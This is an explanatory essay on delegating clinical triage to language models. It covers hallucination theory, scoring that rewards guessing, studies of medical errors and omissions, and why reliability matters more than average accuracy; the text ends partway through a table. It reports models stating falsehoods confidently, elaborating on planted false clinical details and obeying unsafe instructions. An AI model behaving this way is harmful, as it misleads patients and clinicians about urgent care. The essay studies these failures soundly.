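# Hallucination, confidence and human review when clinical triage is delegated to language models

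## What clinical triage is and what delegating it to a language model means

Clinical triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and where they should get it, before anyone has made a diagnosis. Emergency departments do this at the front desk, but much triage happens remotely. A patient phones an advice line or writes to a clinic, and someone who cannot examine them has to choose between an ambulance, an appointment and advice to stay at home. England's telephone service, NHS 111, triages more than 50,000 calls a day, according to Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025) in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*.

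Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer the same patient in seconds, and many patients now ask them. KFF (2026), an American health research organisation, found in May 2026 that 29% of US adults used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) presents a June survey by the Pew Research Center, which found that 15% of adults use chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor, which is a form of triage.

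Health services have been slower to let the software act alone. Even the critics Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026) accept, in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, that the best models rival or exceed physicians on demanding written cases, so low average ability no longer explains this well. The more serious worry is that models make errors that nobody can predict and that read as confidently as correct answers. A popular remedy is to measure the model's uncertainty about each case, let it answer the clear ones and send the doubtful ones to a person. Whether this works depends on which cases software may answer automatically, who decides that, and on what evidence.

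### A call about a headache

Sivanathan and colleagues describe a 41-year-old woman who reports a headache that began the day before. She does not mention that the pain peaked within seconds, that it was the worst of her life, or that it started as she lifted a suitcase. Those details suggest a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can be fatal. Without them, her headache sounds ordinary. In the original case she types into a consumer chatbot, but suppose she phones a nurse instead.

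*Accuracy of urgency allocation in patients with shortness of breath* (Spek, Venekamp and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard procedure for such calls outside office hours in the Netherlands. The nurse picks the main complaint from a list of 56 and works through about five questions. Software then proposes one of five urgency levels: an ambulance at once (U1), care within an hour (U2), within three hours (U3) or within a day (U4), or advice over the telephone (U5). The nurse may overrule the proposal, with or without consulting the supervising general practitioner (GP).

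For a headache, the useful questions include how fast the pain came on, how bad it is, and whether the caller has vomited or has trouble seeing. Britain's public health service, the NHS, tells people to see a GP about a headache that does not improve with treatment, and to seek an urgent appointment or ring 111 if they are also vomiting or have problems with their vision. Cyncoed Medical Centre, a practice in Wales, advises people to ring 999 or go straight to hospital for a headache that came on suddenly and is extremely painful. One answer therefore moves this woman from the bottom of the scale to the top, and she will not volunteer it, so much of the skill in triage lies in asking.

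Asking a patient questions is harder through written messages, because the patient may have gone to bed by the time a nurse replies. The messages also tend to lack basic facts, such as how long the symptom has lasted, how severe it is and what other illnesses the patient has. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) sorts such messages into four levels based on what should happen next, without specifying a diagnosis.

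| Level | What should happen | Typical cues |
|---|---|---|
| Self-care | The patient manages at home | Mild or self-limiting problems, or ones a clinician has already assessed |
| Scheduled visit | Routine appointment | Persistent symptoms, medication renewals |
| Urgent clinician review | A clinician reviews the case within 24 to 48 hours | Worsening pain, signs of infection |
| Emergency referral | Immediate emergency care | Severe chest pain, stroke-like symptoms, collapse |

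Fotland et al. (2024) cite a review in which nurses and doctors at primary-care call centres could handle about half of all calls with self-care advice alone. Automation is attractive in large part because so much staff time goes to people who turn out not to need an appointment.

### Under-triage and over-triage

Under-triage means assigning less urgency than the case needs, so that the woman with the bleed gets an appointment next week. Over-triage means assigning more, so that a woman with a tension headache spends the night in an emergency department and has a scan she did not need. Sivanathan and colleagues rate missing the bleed as orders of magnitude worse than doing the unnecessary scan. Zhou and Li also treat under-triage of urgent cases as the more worrying error. Over-triage still harms patients, because needless referrals crowd emergency departments and the next patient with a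 real bleed waits longer. Sending every caller to hospital would eliminate under-triage, but the service would no longer be sorting patients by urgency.

People regularly make both errors, and any fair comparison with a machine has to start there. For the Danish study *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, a panel of 24 physicians listened to 1,294 recorded calls. They found clinically relevant under-triage in 7.3% of the calls taken by GPs and 3.7% of those taken by nurses using decision software. The nurses' caution also led them to over-triage 9.1% of their calls.

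NHS 111 in England shows the same trade-off on a larger scale. Its call handlers have no medical training and follow a software script. A clinician, usually a nurse, then calls back about half of callers and triages them again. Sexton and colleagues followed 98,946 calls that went through both steps. The clinicians raised far fewer false alarms but missed more urgent cases. Of the patients whom call handlers rated as needing care within two hours, 21% went to an emergency department within a day of the clinician's call, compared with 46% of those whom clinicians rated that way. Emergency staff later placed 3,003 of the patients in the two most urgent classes. Call handlers had recommended care within an hour for 53% of them, and clinicians for only 23%.

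Telephone triage is less reliable for high-risk patients. Spek and colleagues studied 1,833 adults who phoned about shortness of breath, of whom 305 turned out to have a life-threatening condition, such as heart failure or a clot in the lung. The Dutch triage software proposed one of the top two urgency levels for 170 of the 305 (56%), and for 39% of the other callers. Nurses and GPs changed the proposed level in 553 calls. Their changes removed some false alarms, but left 165 of the 305 at a top level, five fewer than the software had proposed. These figures are probably not typical, because breathlessness is hard to judge by telephone and the study took place during the COVID-19 pandemic. But *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* cites a systematic review with a similar pattern, which judged telephone triage safe for 97% of all patients but only 46% in studies of high-risk groups.

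These numbers measure different things. The Danish panel judged the conversation, the Dutch researchers looked up the eventual diagnosis, and the English study counted hospital visits, some of which patients presumably made because a nurse told them to. No study can directly observe the "correct" urgency of a call, so error rates for language models have the same problem.

### How a language model produces its answer

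A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to estimate which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. It writes a reply by picking a likely continuation, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers then train it further, partly to produce replies that people rate as helpful. This one procedure produces the model's grammar, tone and medical vocabulary, and it runs the same way whether the resulting sentence is true or false. A nurse who is guessing tends to slow down or ask a colleague. A model hedges only where training has made hedging words likely, and those may not be the places where it is likely to be wrong. Sivanathan and colleagues argue that neither stage of training accounts for the fact that some triage errors are worse than others. That seems right by default, although developers could reward caution in the later stage. A patient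 reading the reply cannot tell from its prose whether such training has worked for their case.

### Degrees of delegation

Suppose the woman writes to her clinic at nine in the evening: "Headache since yesterday, quite bad. Paracetamol isn't helping much. Do I need to see someone?" A language model replies that this is probably a tension headache and that she should book a routine appointment if it lasts another week. The reply is wrong because of what she left out. What happens next depends on how much the clinic has delegated to the model.

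In the most cautious arrangement, the model drafts a reply and a clinician decides. A nurse reads the woman's message and may well discard the draft to ask how quickly the pain came on. Under prior approval, the model makes the decision and a clinician must accept or reject it before it takes effect. The nurse has to form a view of the patient, while the approving physician has to find any fault in a finished, sensible-looking reply, perhaps the fortieth that evening. In *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) call both arrangements "human-in-the-loop". They point out that when clinicians change little, it may be because the drafts are good or because the review is poor.

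In retrospective review, the woman gets her reply at one minute past nine and a clinician reads the exchange afterwards, either because the clinic checks every exchange or because this one fell into a sample. Poursoltan and colleagues call this "human-on-the-loop" oversight and ask whether staff find errors while they can still correct them. Review the next morning is soon enough for an acne prescription but may be too late for a brain haemorrhage. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes several arrangements, including that of the French insurer Alan, which has a physician rate each reply from its chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes.

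A clinic that wants to save more labour can let the software answer most messages. The software scores each message, sends those with doubtful scores to a nurse, and replies automatically to the rest. This means it also determines which cases a person sees. If the woman's message gets a reassuring score because nothing in it looks unusual, no nurse will read it that night, so the skill of the nurses on duty won't help her.

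At the far end of the range, no human reviews the model's output. The woman types the same words into a consumer chatbot, reads the reply and goes to bed. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a product for health questions. US users can connect their medical records to it, according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026). People were already using general chatbots this way. In AP's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026), a Texas woman who usually consults ChatGPT before booking an appointment said, "It'll let me know if something's serious or not."

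Real services mix these arrangements, and some don't fit any of them neatly. Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, with 100 patients at a primary-care clinic in Boston. A physician watched each chat live, ready to interrupt. No physician had to stop a chat, though clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care. Live supervision suits a trial, but it occupies a physician for every conversation. A clinic can also log a model's answers without showing them to anyone and compare them with what happened to the patients. This provides some of the evidence for delegating triage later, without delegating any during the test. Outside triage, a few programmes have gone further. Poursoltan and colleagues mention one in Utah that lets AI models refill prescriptions.

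### Terms for errors and for confidence

If the model's reply to the woman stated that her records show a normal brain scan last year, and no such scan existed, that would be a hallucination, a plausible statement that is false or unsupported by its sources but presented as fact. The reply she received contains no question about the onset of the pain and no mention of the emergency department. This is an omission, a failure to raise or recommend something the case required. Researchers have good reason to count omissions separately from hallucinations, because a checker looking for false sentences can find every sentence defensible and pass the reply. Omissions are also common. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a benchmark of 4,249 management decisions in which omissions made up 76.6% of the errors.

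The score used to decide whether a message goes to a nurse is an uncertainty signal, meaning any number that is supposed to show how likely the model's answer is to be wrong. Such a signal can be judged on its calibration and its discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches results, so about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence should be right. Discrimination is how well the signal ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever the numbers themselves. A signal can have one without the other. A model that is right nine times in ten and reports 90% confidence every time has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its score is useless for choosing which messages a nurse should read. If another model reported 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one, it would be poorly calibrated, but a clinic could catch every error by sending the messages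 scored 98% to a nurse.

When the signal looks bad, the model may decline to answer, which is called abstention, or the system may send the case to a person, which is called deferral or sometimes escalation. A consumer chatbot can abstain, but it has no clinic staff to defer to, so the woman with the headache would get no triage decision.

When a system defers some cases to nurses, coverage is the share of cases it handles automatically, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 messages a week. The system answers 700 and gets 14 wrong, so coverage is 70% and selective risk is 2%. The clinic then raises the confidence required for an automatic reply, and the system answers 400 and gets 4 wrong. Coverage falls to 40% and selective risk to 1%, but the nurses now have 600 messages to read instead of 300. Selective risk counts all errors equally, so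 four needless appointments and four missed haemorrhages give the same 1%. It also excludes any mistakes tired nurses make on the 600 messages they read.

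## Why language models state false things with confidence

The reply that sent the woman with the headache to bed did not look like a guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by OpenAI researchers, explains how both stages of training lead models to present guesses as knowledge. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text, and it picks up errors for statistical reasons even if the text contains none. Post-training is supposed to remove those errors, but many survive because developers grade models with tests that reward guessing.

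"Why Language Models Hallucinate" opens with an example from May 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, although the prompt told it to answer only if it knew.

### How pretraining produces errors

Writing a true sentence looks like a different task from judging whether a sentence is true. Kalai and colleagues show that writing is at least as hard. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the training text and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random, and the task is to label each item valid or invalid. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every string of words. Set a cut-off at one divided by the number of plausible falsehoods, and label as valid whatever the model rates as more probable than that. The mistakes on this test put a floor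 under the rate at which the model itself produces falsehoods:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid statements ÷ false statements) − δ

The proof treats the test's two kinds of mistake separately. The first is accepting a falsehood. Every accepted falsehood has a probability above the cut-off, so if the test accepts a tenth of all falsehoods, the model must produce falsehoods at least a tenth of the time. The second is rejecting a true statement because the model rates it as improbable. If a tenth of the training text falls below the cut-off, a model that matches its training text overall will put about a tenth of its own output there too. Nearly all of that output is false, because true statements are few and each gets very little probability below the cut-off. The two amounts of false output add up, and since true statements and falsehoods each made up half the test, the sum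 is twice the misclassification rate.

The term δ is the gap between the share of the training text above the cut-off and the share of the model's output above it. Pretraining pushes this gap towards zero, because a model with a large gap could improve its training score by scaling the probabilities above the cut-off up or down. Kalai and colleagues call a small gap calibration, which is a weaker sense of the word than the usual one, in which stated confidence matches the share of right answers. In their sense, a freshly pretrained model that never erred would have to be badly calibrated.

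A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the first correction is only about half a percentage point. If a model cannot tell the right date from the wrong ones, its misclassification rate can approach one half, and the floor on its error rate then approaches 100%. Triage is closer to a multiple-choice exam. When a question has exactly one right answer among C options and the model must choose one, the floor is 2 × (1 − 1/C) times the lowest misclassification rate that any model of that family could reach. The multiplier is 1.5 for the four levels that Zhou and Li use. If the best such model mislabels 10% of the items in the valid-or-invalid test, any model of that family will give at least 15% of messages the wrong level.

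How often a fact appears in the training text matters most when the fact can't be inferred from other facts, as with a person's birthday. Einstein's birthday appears in many places and models seldom get it wrong, but another person's may appear only once, in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

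The reasoning comes from an estimate by Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, we can use the facts that appear once in the training data to estimate how many facts the model has never seen and so has no information about. The theorem subtracts a margin for chance, about 1.5 percentage points at 100 million training examples. It also shows that a well-calibrated method can get close to the minimum error rate, so in this idealised setting the share of facts seen once is a nearly exact estimate of that minimum.

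Medical facts vary in how often they appear in a model's training text. Textbooks repeat that a sudden, severe headache can mean a bleed. The names of the researchers who ran a small trial may appear only once. The training text doesn't show whether a particular woman had a brain scan last year, so a model without her records can only guess or decline to answer.

Some errors have causes other than a lack of information. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D. Both models presumably had the information, but V3 was poor at the task. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text and make errors on questions unlike anything in it.

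### Grading that rewards guessing

A pretrained model's probabilities reflect its uncertainty. OpenAI's 2023 plots for GPT-4 show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred answers. A patient reading a reply does not see these probabilities.

Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame for confident errors after post-training on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than declining to answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit at best.

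Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both can answer 70 correctly, and a guess on any of the other 30 has a one in five chance of being right. The first model leaves those 30 blank and scores 70. The second guesses and scores 76, so it ranks higher even though it gave 24 false answers in the same tone as its true ones. This kind of grading also gives no credit for requests for clarification, so a model that asked a patient how quickly her pain came on would score zero on that question.

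They propose keeping the benchmarks and changing the scoring. Each question would state a confidence threshold, t, and the scoring rule: a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1, and "I don't know" earns 0. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can then expect p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The table applies the rule to an answer held with 80% confidence and to the two models above.

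| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 80% confidence | Model that declines | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.8 | 70 | 76 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 70 | 52 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | 70 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | 70 | −140 |

Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3. They want the question to state the threshold so that a model can adjust its caution. They also want mainstream benchmarks to use the rule, because a few separate hallucination tests would have little effect while many others reward guessing.

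Kalai and colleagues support the pretraining part of their explanation with theorems, but the part about grading is an argument from incentives, supported by a survey of benchmarks and not by training the same model under both scoring rules. The argument is plausible, but benchmarks are not the only pressure towards confident answers. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, note that people who rate replies during post-training tend to prefer replies that agree with them. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, cites experiments in which many users preferred a confident falsehood to an admission of ignorance. If users do prefer confident answers, new scoring rules will remove only some of the pressure. The benchmarks also do not seem to have changed much. A year after Kalai and colleagues made their proposal,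 *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) still described benchmarks as lacking an incentive to abstain.

The proposal also fits triage imperfectly. Like selective risk, it counts all errors equally. Kalai and colleagues accept that a penalty matched to real harm would be better, but think it impractical for a general benchmark. Their framework also excludes errors that depend on something outside the prompt, such as the headache reply. Most people who type what the woman typed do not have a bleed. A model could be over 90% confident in "tension headache", be right about over 90% of such messages, and pass the strictest threshold in the table while wrongly reassuring her.

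### Whether hallucination can be eliminated

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) prove a version of the claim that no language model could ever be free of hallucination, using a technique that Georg Cantor used to compare infinite sets. They number all the models in some broad class and all possible questions. They then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's output, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's output, and so on, so every model gets at least one question wrong. If the correct answer to each question instead differs from the outputs of all the models up to that number, every model gets infinitely many wrong. This is true regardless of the model's design or the quality of its training data.

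Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) repeat the argument in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* and add a more natural example, noting that users do ask models whether a loop in their code will terminate. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. A model that must answer yes or no to such questions will therefore be wrong on infinitely many of them.

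These results are weaker than they sound. Xu and colleagues choose the correct answers specifically to defeat the models, whereas correct answers in medicine are not chosen that way. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger theorem, in which a single set of correct answers makes every model fail on infinitely many questions, but still argues that hallucination can be made negligible in practice. Both claims can be true because an infinite set of questions can be a tiny share of those people ask.

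Xu and colleagues also count any output other than the one correct output as a hallucination, including "I don't know". *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) objects that declining to answer should not simply count as a wrong answer, and that many supposedly inevitable errors disappear once a model may decline. Kalai and colleagues make the same point with a simple program that uses a table of known answers and a calculator, says "I don't know" to everything else, and so never hallucinates. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for models that have had no training beyond pretraining.

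The toy system is not much use, though, and Imamura shows that part of the impossibility remains as a limit on usefulness. A system that always abstains never errs, so what matters is how many questions a system can answer without erring. A formal theory of arithmetic proves some statements, refutes others and leaves the rest undecided. No program that always finishes can answer yes to every provable statement and no to every refutable one, even if it is allowed any response to the undecided ones. A system that never errs must therefore abstain on some questions that have a settled answer. This limit disappears in simpler domains, such as arithmetic with addition alone.

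A clinic faces a similar trade between errors and coverage, but because it lacks information about the patient, not because of a limit on what can be computed. Imamura says that the theorem does not estimate real hallucination rates. All these proofs are compatible with an error rate of one in ten or one in a billion, so they are a poor argument for or against delegating triage. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* discusses a related theorem, by Bastounis and colleagues, on systems that reason consistently and never answer wrongly. Such a system must in effect compute when to give up, but the paper does not claim that the confidence thresholds in use today do so.

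### Invented and unsupported content in medicine

Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, tested 11 models on seven tasks in medical reasoning and finding biomedical information. They counted an output as a hallucination if it was false, illogical or unsupported by clinical evidence in a way that could alter a decision. The median share of responses free of hallucination was 77% for the seven general-purpose models and 51% for the four specialised medical models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, among the best, scored 87.6%, and over 97% when told to reason step by step. MedGemma, a Google model trained on medical text, scored between 28.6% and 61.9%. These models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

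The physicians' audit may be less outdated. It attributed 64–72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events, rather than to missing knowledge. For example, a model may describe a drug's effects correctly but still attribute to it a symptom that began a week before the first dose. This error seems more like DeepSeek-V3 miscounting letters than a model getting a birthday wrong, and it suggests that looking facts up will correct only some medical errors. Step-by-step reasoning reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons that Kim and colleagues made. But their definition of hallucination includes illogical output, which presumably raises the share due to reasoning. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of the field, also advises caution because the figure comes from one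 study and one dataset.

Exam-style questions are a poor guide to how often a model invents things when working from a patient's actual notes. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025), GPT-4 summarised 100 visits to an emergency department in San Francisco. Hallucinations appeared in 42% of the summaries, and 47% left out relevant information. Most of the errors were minor. The errors' average potential for harm was 0.57 on a seven-point scale, and only three were rated as possibly causing permanent harm. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so one might expect a hospital product in 2026 to do much better.

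Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated such a product, Epic IP Insights, which summarises patients' notes in the hospital's electronic records. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports their results from a health system with seven hospitals. The researchers built an automatic detector that split each summary into single claims and looked for hallucinations. In 671 summaries, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims, or about seven per summary. Physicians and the detector agreed on 97% of 295 claims, which is good, but those claims came from only five summaries, a very small sample for checking a detector then applied to 40,000 claims. If all the disagreements had been false alarms, the true rate would be nearer 9%, which is still high.

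Two other findings are arguably more worrying. On average, the tool drew on only 5.8% of the notes available for each patient. Hospital notes are repetitive, so it did not necessarily miss 94% of what mattered, but a doctor who reads only the summary cannot tell what it left out. The researchers also compared 385 pairs of original and regenerated summaries. Only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning, so a doctor who regenerates a summary might learn something different about the patient.

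### False details in the prompt

Patients misremember the names of drugs, and referral letters contain mistakes. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tested how chatbots respond to medical questions that contain an invented detail. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, a single made-up term could trigger a detailed, decisive answer "based entirely on fiction". The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid (Medical Economics, 2025). An answer passed if it expressed doubt, flagged the detail as possibly wrong or left it out.

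The average hallucination rate across the models was 66%, and a cautionary instruction in the prompt cut it to 44%. Lowering the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words less random, had little effect. This fits Kalai and colleagues' account. If the most likely response to a question about an invented disease is a paragraph describing it, a model that sticks more closely to likely words will still write that paragraph.

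These 2025 results come from a test designed to make models fail, so they do not show how often patients encounter the problem. A follow-up study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, announced in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, used more realistic conditions, planting false advice in realistic hospital notes and in social media conversations. HealthLeaders' *Mount Sinai study reveals AI's 47% error rate with fake docs' notes* (2026) reports that the notes misled the models more easily than the conversations did. This is a problem for any triage system that reads patient records, because an old mistake in the file looks like a doctor's advice.

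Developers can easily add cautionary instructions, but these help only partly. In a later study led by Mount Sinai, 20 open-weight models received unsafe clinical instructions, and brief safety reminders reduced their harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, according to Market Business News' *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*. The experiment measured whether models obeyed unsafe instructions, not whether they made up facts, but its findings on consistency are relevant to both problems. When the researchers repeated a request ten times, all ten responses fell in the same category in only 80.4% of the sets, and some of the remaining sets included both safe and harmful choices.

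### Omissions

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark that counts what models leave out. They drew 100 cases across ten specialties from written questions that primary-care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. They then listed 4,249 actions a doctor might plausibly take in these cases, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or sending the patient to an emergency department. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. Failing to recommend an action rated 9 counts as a severe omission, and recommending one rated 1 counts as a severe error of commission. All three had to agree before an error counted as severe.

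The latest results come from tests in May and June 2026 of 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across systems. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The 76.6% figure for omissions that Sivanathan and colleagues cite comes from the same benchmark. The clinical search tools had the lowest error rates, so giving a model access to references seems to help. All the models did worse when Wu and colleagues changed case details that should not have affected the advice.

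These rates measure potential harm, not hallucination, and they probably overstate the problem somewhat. The automatic grader was strict and often scored an action as omitted when the model implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model might not have treated as part of the question. Most of the cases were puzzling but not urgent. Wu and colleagues also added clarifying details, so the benchmark does not test whether a model would detect that a patient had left something out, which is the danger in the headache case.

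They also scored a hypothetical adviser who recommends nothing. This adviser never hallucinates, but it had the potential to cause severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model they tested. The scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues gives "I don't know" zero points, as if declining to answer did no harm. That assumption is reasonable on an exam, and fairly reasonable in a clinic where a nurse then handles the message, but not for someone alone with a consumer chatbot.

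### Whether "hallucination" is the right name for the obstacle

Researchers have argued for years about the word "hallucination". Müller and colleagues cite a survey of fourteen databases that found no consistent usage. They also cite a philosophical objection that a model does not misperceive anything, because it produces text without regard to truth. In medicine the word has also become very broad. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* calls it an umbrella term and divides it into seven categories, which include neglecting information in the prompt, recommending something unsafe and failing to follow instructions. The term then covers nearly any bad answer, so a reported hallucination rate means little until one knows what the researchers counted.

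If "hallucination" means only false or unsupported statements, the term is too narrow to describe what holds back the delegation of triage to language models. If the NOHARM results are roughly right, a model that never made a false statement would still make most of the severe errors on that benchmark. The distinction between false statements and omissions also affects which remedies make sense, because a checker needs a list of what a safe reply should contain to notice a missing question about the onset of pain.

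Reducing false statements may make models omit more. Kalai and colleagues count leaving out dubious details as a legitimate way for a model to express uncertainty, and they criticize current benchmarks for giving no credit for it. Omitting a birthday from a biography does no harm, but in triage the dubious detail may be a one-in-a-hundred possibility of a bleed, and a model that had learned to mention only what it was sure of would leave out that warning. Wu and colleagues already find that nearly all models are better at avoiding bad recommendations than at including all the necessary ones.

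"Confident error" would be a better name for the obstacle, since it covers both the invented scan and the missing question. Wu and colleagues observe that an incomplete answer from a trusted system looks identical to a complete one. Software that judges a reply by its wording may have as much difficulty telling them apart as the patient does, because every sentence in the reply to the woman with the headache could score as near-certain.

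## Why reliability, not average accuracy, decides whether work can be delegated

A company selling a triage model to a clinic will probably quote its accuracy, the share of cases it gets right. This figure cannot settle whether the model should work alone if three things are true: some errors do far more harm than others, the most harmful ones are rare and hard to foresee, and a clinic that has to check every output in full saves little by using the model. In that case, the clinic needs to know about the model's reliability, meaning how consistent, robust and predictable its performance is and how bad its failures are.

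### Errors with unequal costs

Suppose 10,000 patients contact a service, and 200 of them have emergencies. System A makes 500 errors, 20 of which are missed emergencies. System B makes 1,000 errors but misses only 2 emergencies. On a benchmark that counts right answers, A scores 95% and B scores 90%. Now suppose a missed emergency counts as 1,000 units of harm and any other error as 1 unit. The table adds a third policy, sending everyone to hospital.

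| | Accuracy | Missed emergencies | Other errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95% | 20 | 480 | 20,480 |
| System B | 90% | 2 | 998 | 2,998 |
| Everyone to hospital | 2% | 0 | 9,800 | 9,800 |

The figure of 1,000 is made up, but the ranking of A and B doesn't depend much on it. B misses 18 fewer emergencies and makes 518 more of the lesser errors, so it is better if a miss is more than about 29 times as bad as a lesser error. Sivanathan and colleagues' view that missing a brain bleed is orders of magnitude worse than an unnecessary scan would put the ratio well above that. If the ratio were 20, A would be better.

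The last row shows why the units shouldn't be taken too literally. Sending everyone to hospital is right 2% of the time and still costs less than half as much as A. No health service would do it, because needless visits get more expensive as their number grows. B also produces more needless visits than A, so counting each as a flat 1 unit understates B's cost somewhat. But B would still cost less than A if each lesser error cost 30 units.

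Some errors therefore do more harm than others, and that alone makes average accuracy a bad guide. Weighting each error by its harm and reporting the total would be an easy remedy, but nearly all of A's total comes from 20 cases out of 10,000, and a clinic usually has very little evidence about cases that rare.

### How much testing a rare error needs

A model that catches every emergency in a test may still have a miss rate above zero. By the rule of three, if the test contains n emergencies and the model catches them all, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/n. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of catching all n emergencies is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Any higher miss rate would produce a perfect record less than 5% of the time.

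A system that caught all 200 emergencies in the example could still miss 1.5% of them in the long run. To show that it misses under 1%, a clinic needs about 300 emergencies with none missed. If 2% of contacts are emergencies, the clinic would have to follow about 15,000 contacts. With one miss, it would need about 475 emergencies, or nearly 24,000 contacts. System B, which missed 2 of 200, could have a true miss rate of about 3%.

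These numbers are not large for a national service. NHS 111 takes 15,000 calls in under eight hours. Finding out which callers had emergencies is harder, because it means following up everyone, including the thousands whom the system told to stay at home. A researcher can avoid the wait by collecting 300 emergency cases from old records, but those cases have to resemble what patients say. A case written up after the diagnosis will tend to mention that the headache peaked within seconds, which a caller may not mention. "Emergency" also covers many conditions. If only five of the 300 cases are brain bleeds, catching all 300 gives a clinic almost no evidence about how reliably the system catches brain bleeds. Strictly speaking, the count also starts again when the developer updates the model, although results from the previous version presumably still provide some evidence.

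Other industries work with far stricter targets. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that US aviation regulators aim for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, an airline would have to fly three billion hours without a catastrophe to demonstrate this directly. Engineers instead list the ways each component can fail, estimate how likely each failure is, and calculate the risk for the whole aircraft. Nobody has a comparable list for a language model, so assessing its reliability depends more on tests on real cases.

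### Failures that can be foreseen

A high miss rate is less of a problem if the misses are easy to predict. Suppose all 20 of the emergencies that A misses come from the 300 patients who report a headache. The clinic can send every patient with a headache to a nurse and let A handle the other 9,700 contacts, where it missed no emergencies. If the 20 are scattered among contacts that look like all the others, the clinic has no way to pick out which contacts to send to a nurse, even though A's accuracy is still 95%.

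Some of the danger in triage is foreseeable. People doing telephone triage do badly with breathless callers, and a cautious service could keep groups like this away from software. A patient with a serious headache that sounds ordinary is harder to protect, because the service would have to exclude a very common complaint for the sake of a few people. Ideally, the model's confidence would drop on the cases it gets wrong.

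Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested AI agents for this and several other properties that accuracy does not measure. AI agents are language models that take actions such as searching the web or changing a booking. The team borrowed four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering, and split them into twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What it covers | Metrics |
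|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task | Outcome; mix of actions; order of actions; use of time and money |
| Robustness | Whether it copes when conditions change | Faults in its tools; changed data formats; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether its confidence shows when it will fail | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score, which reflects both |
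| Safety | How often it breaks set rules, and how much harm results | Compliance; severity of violations |

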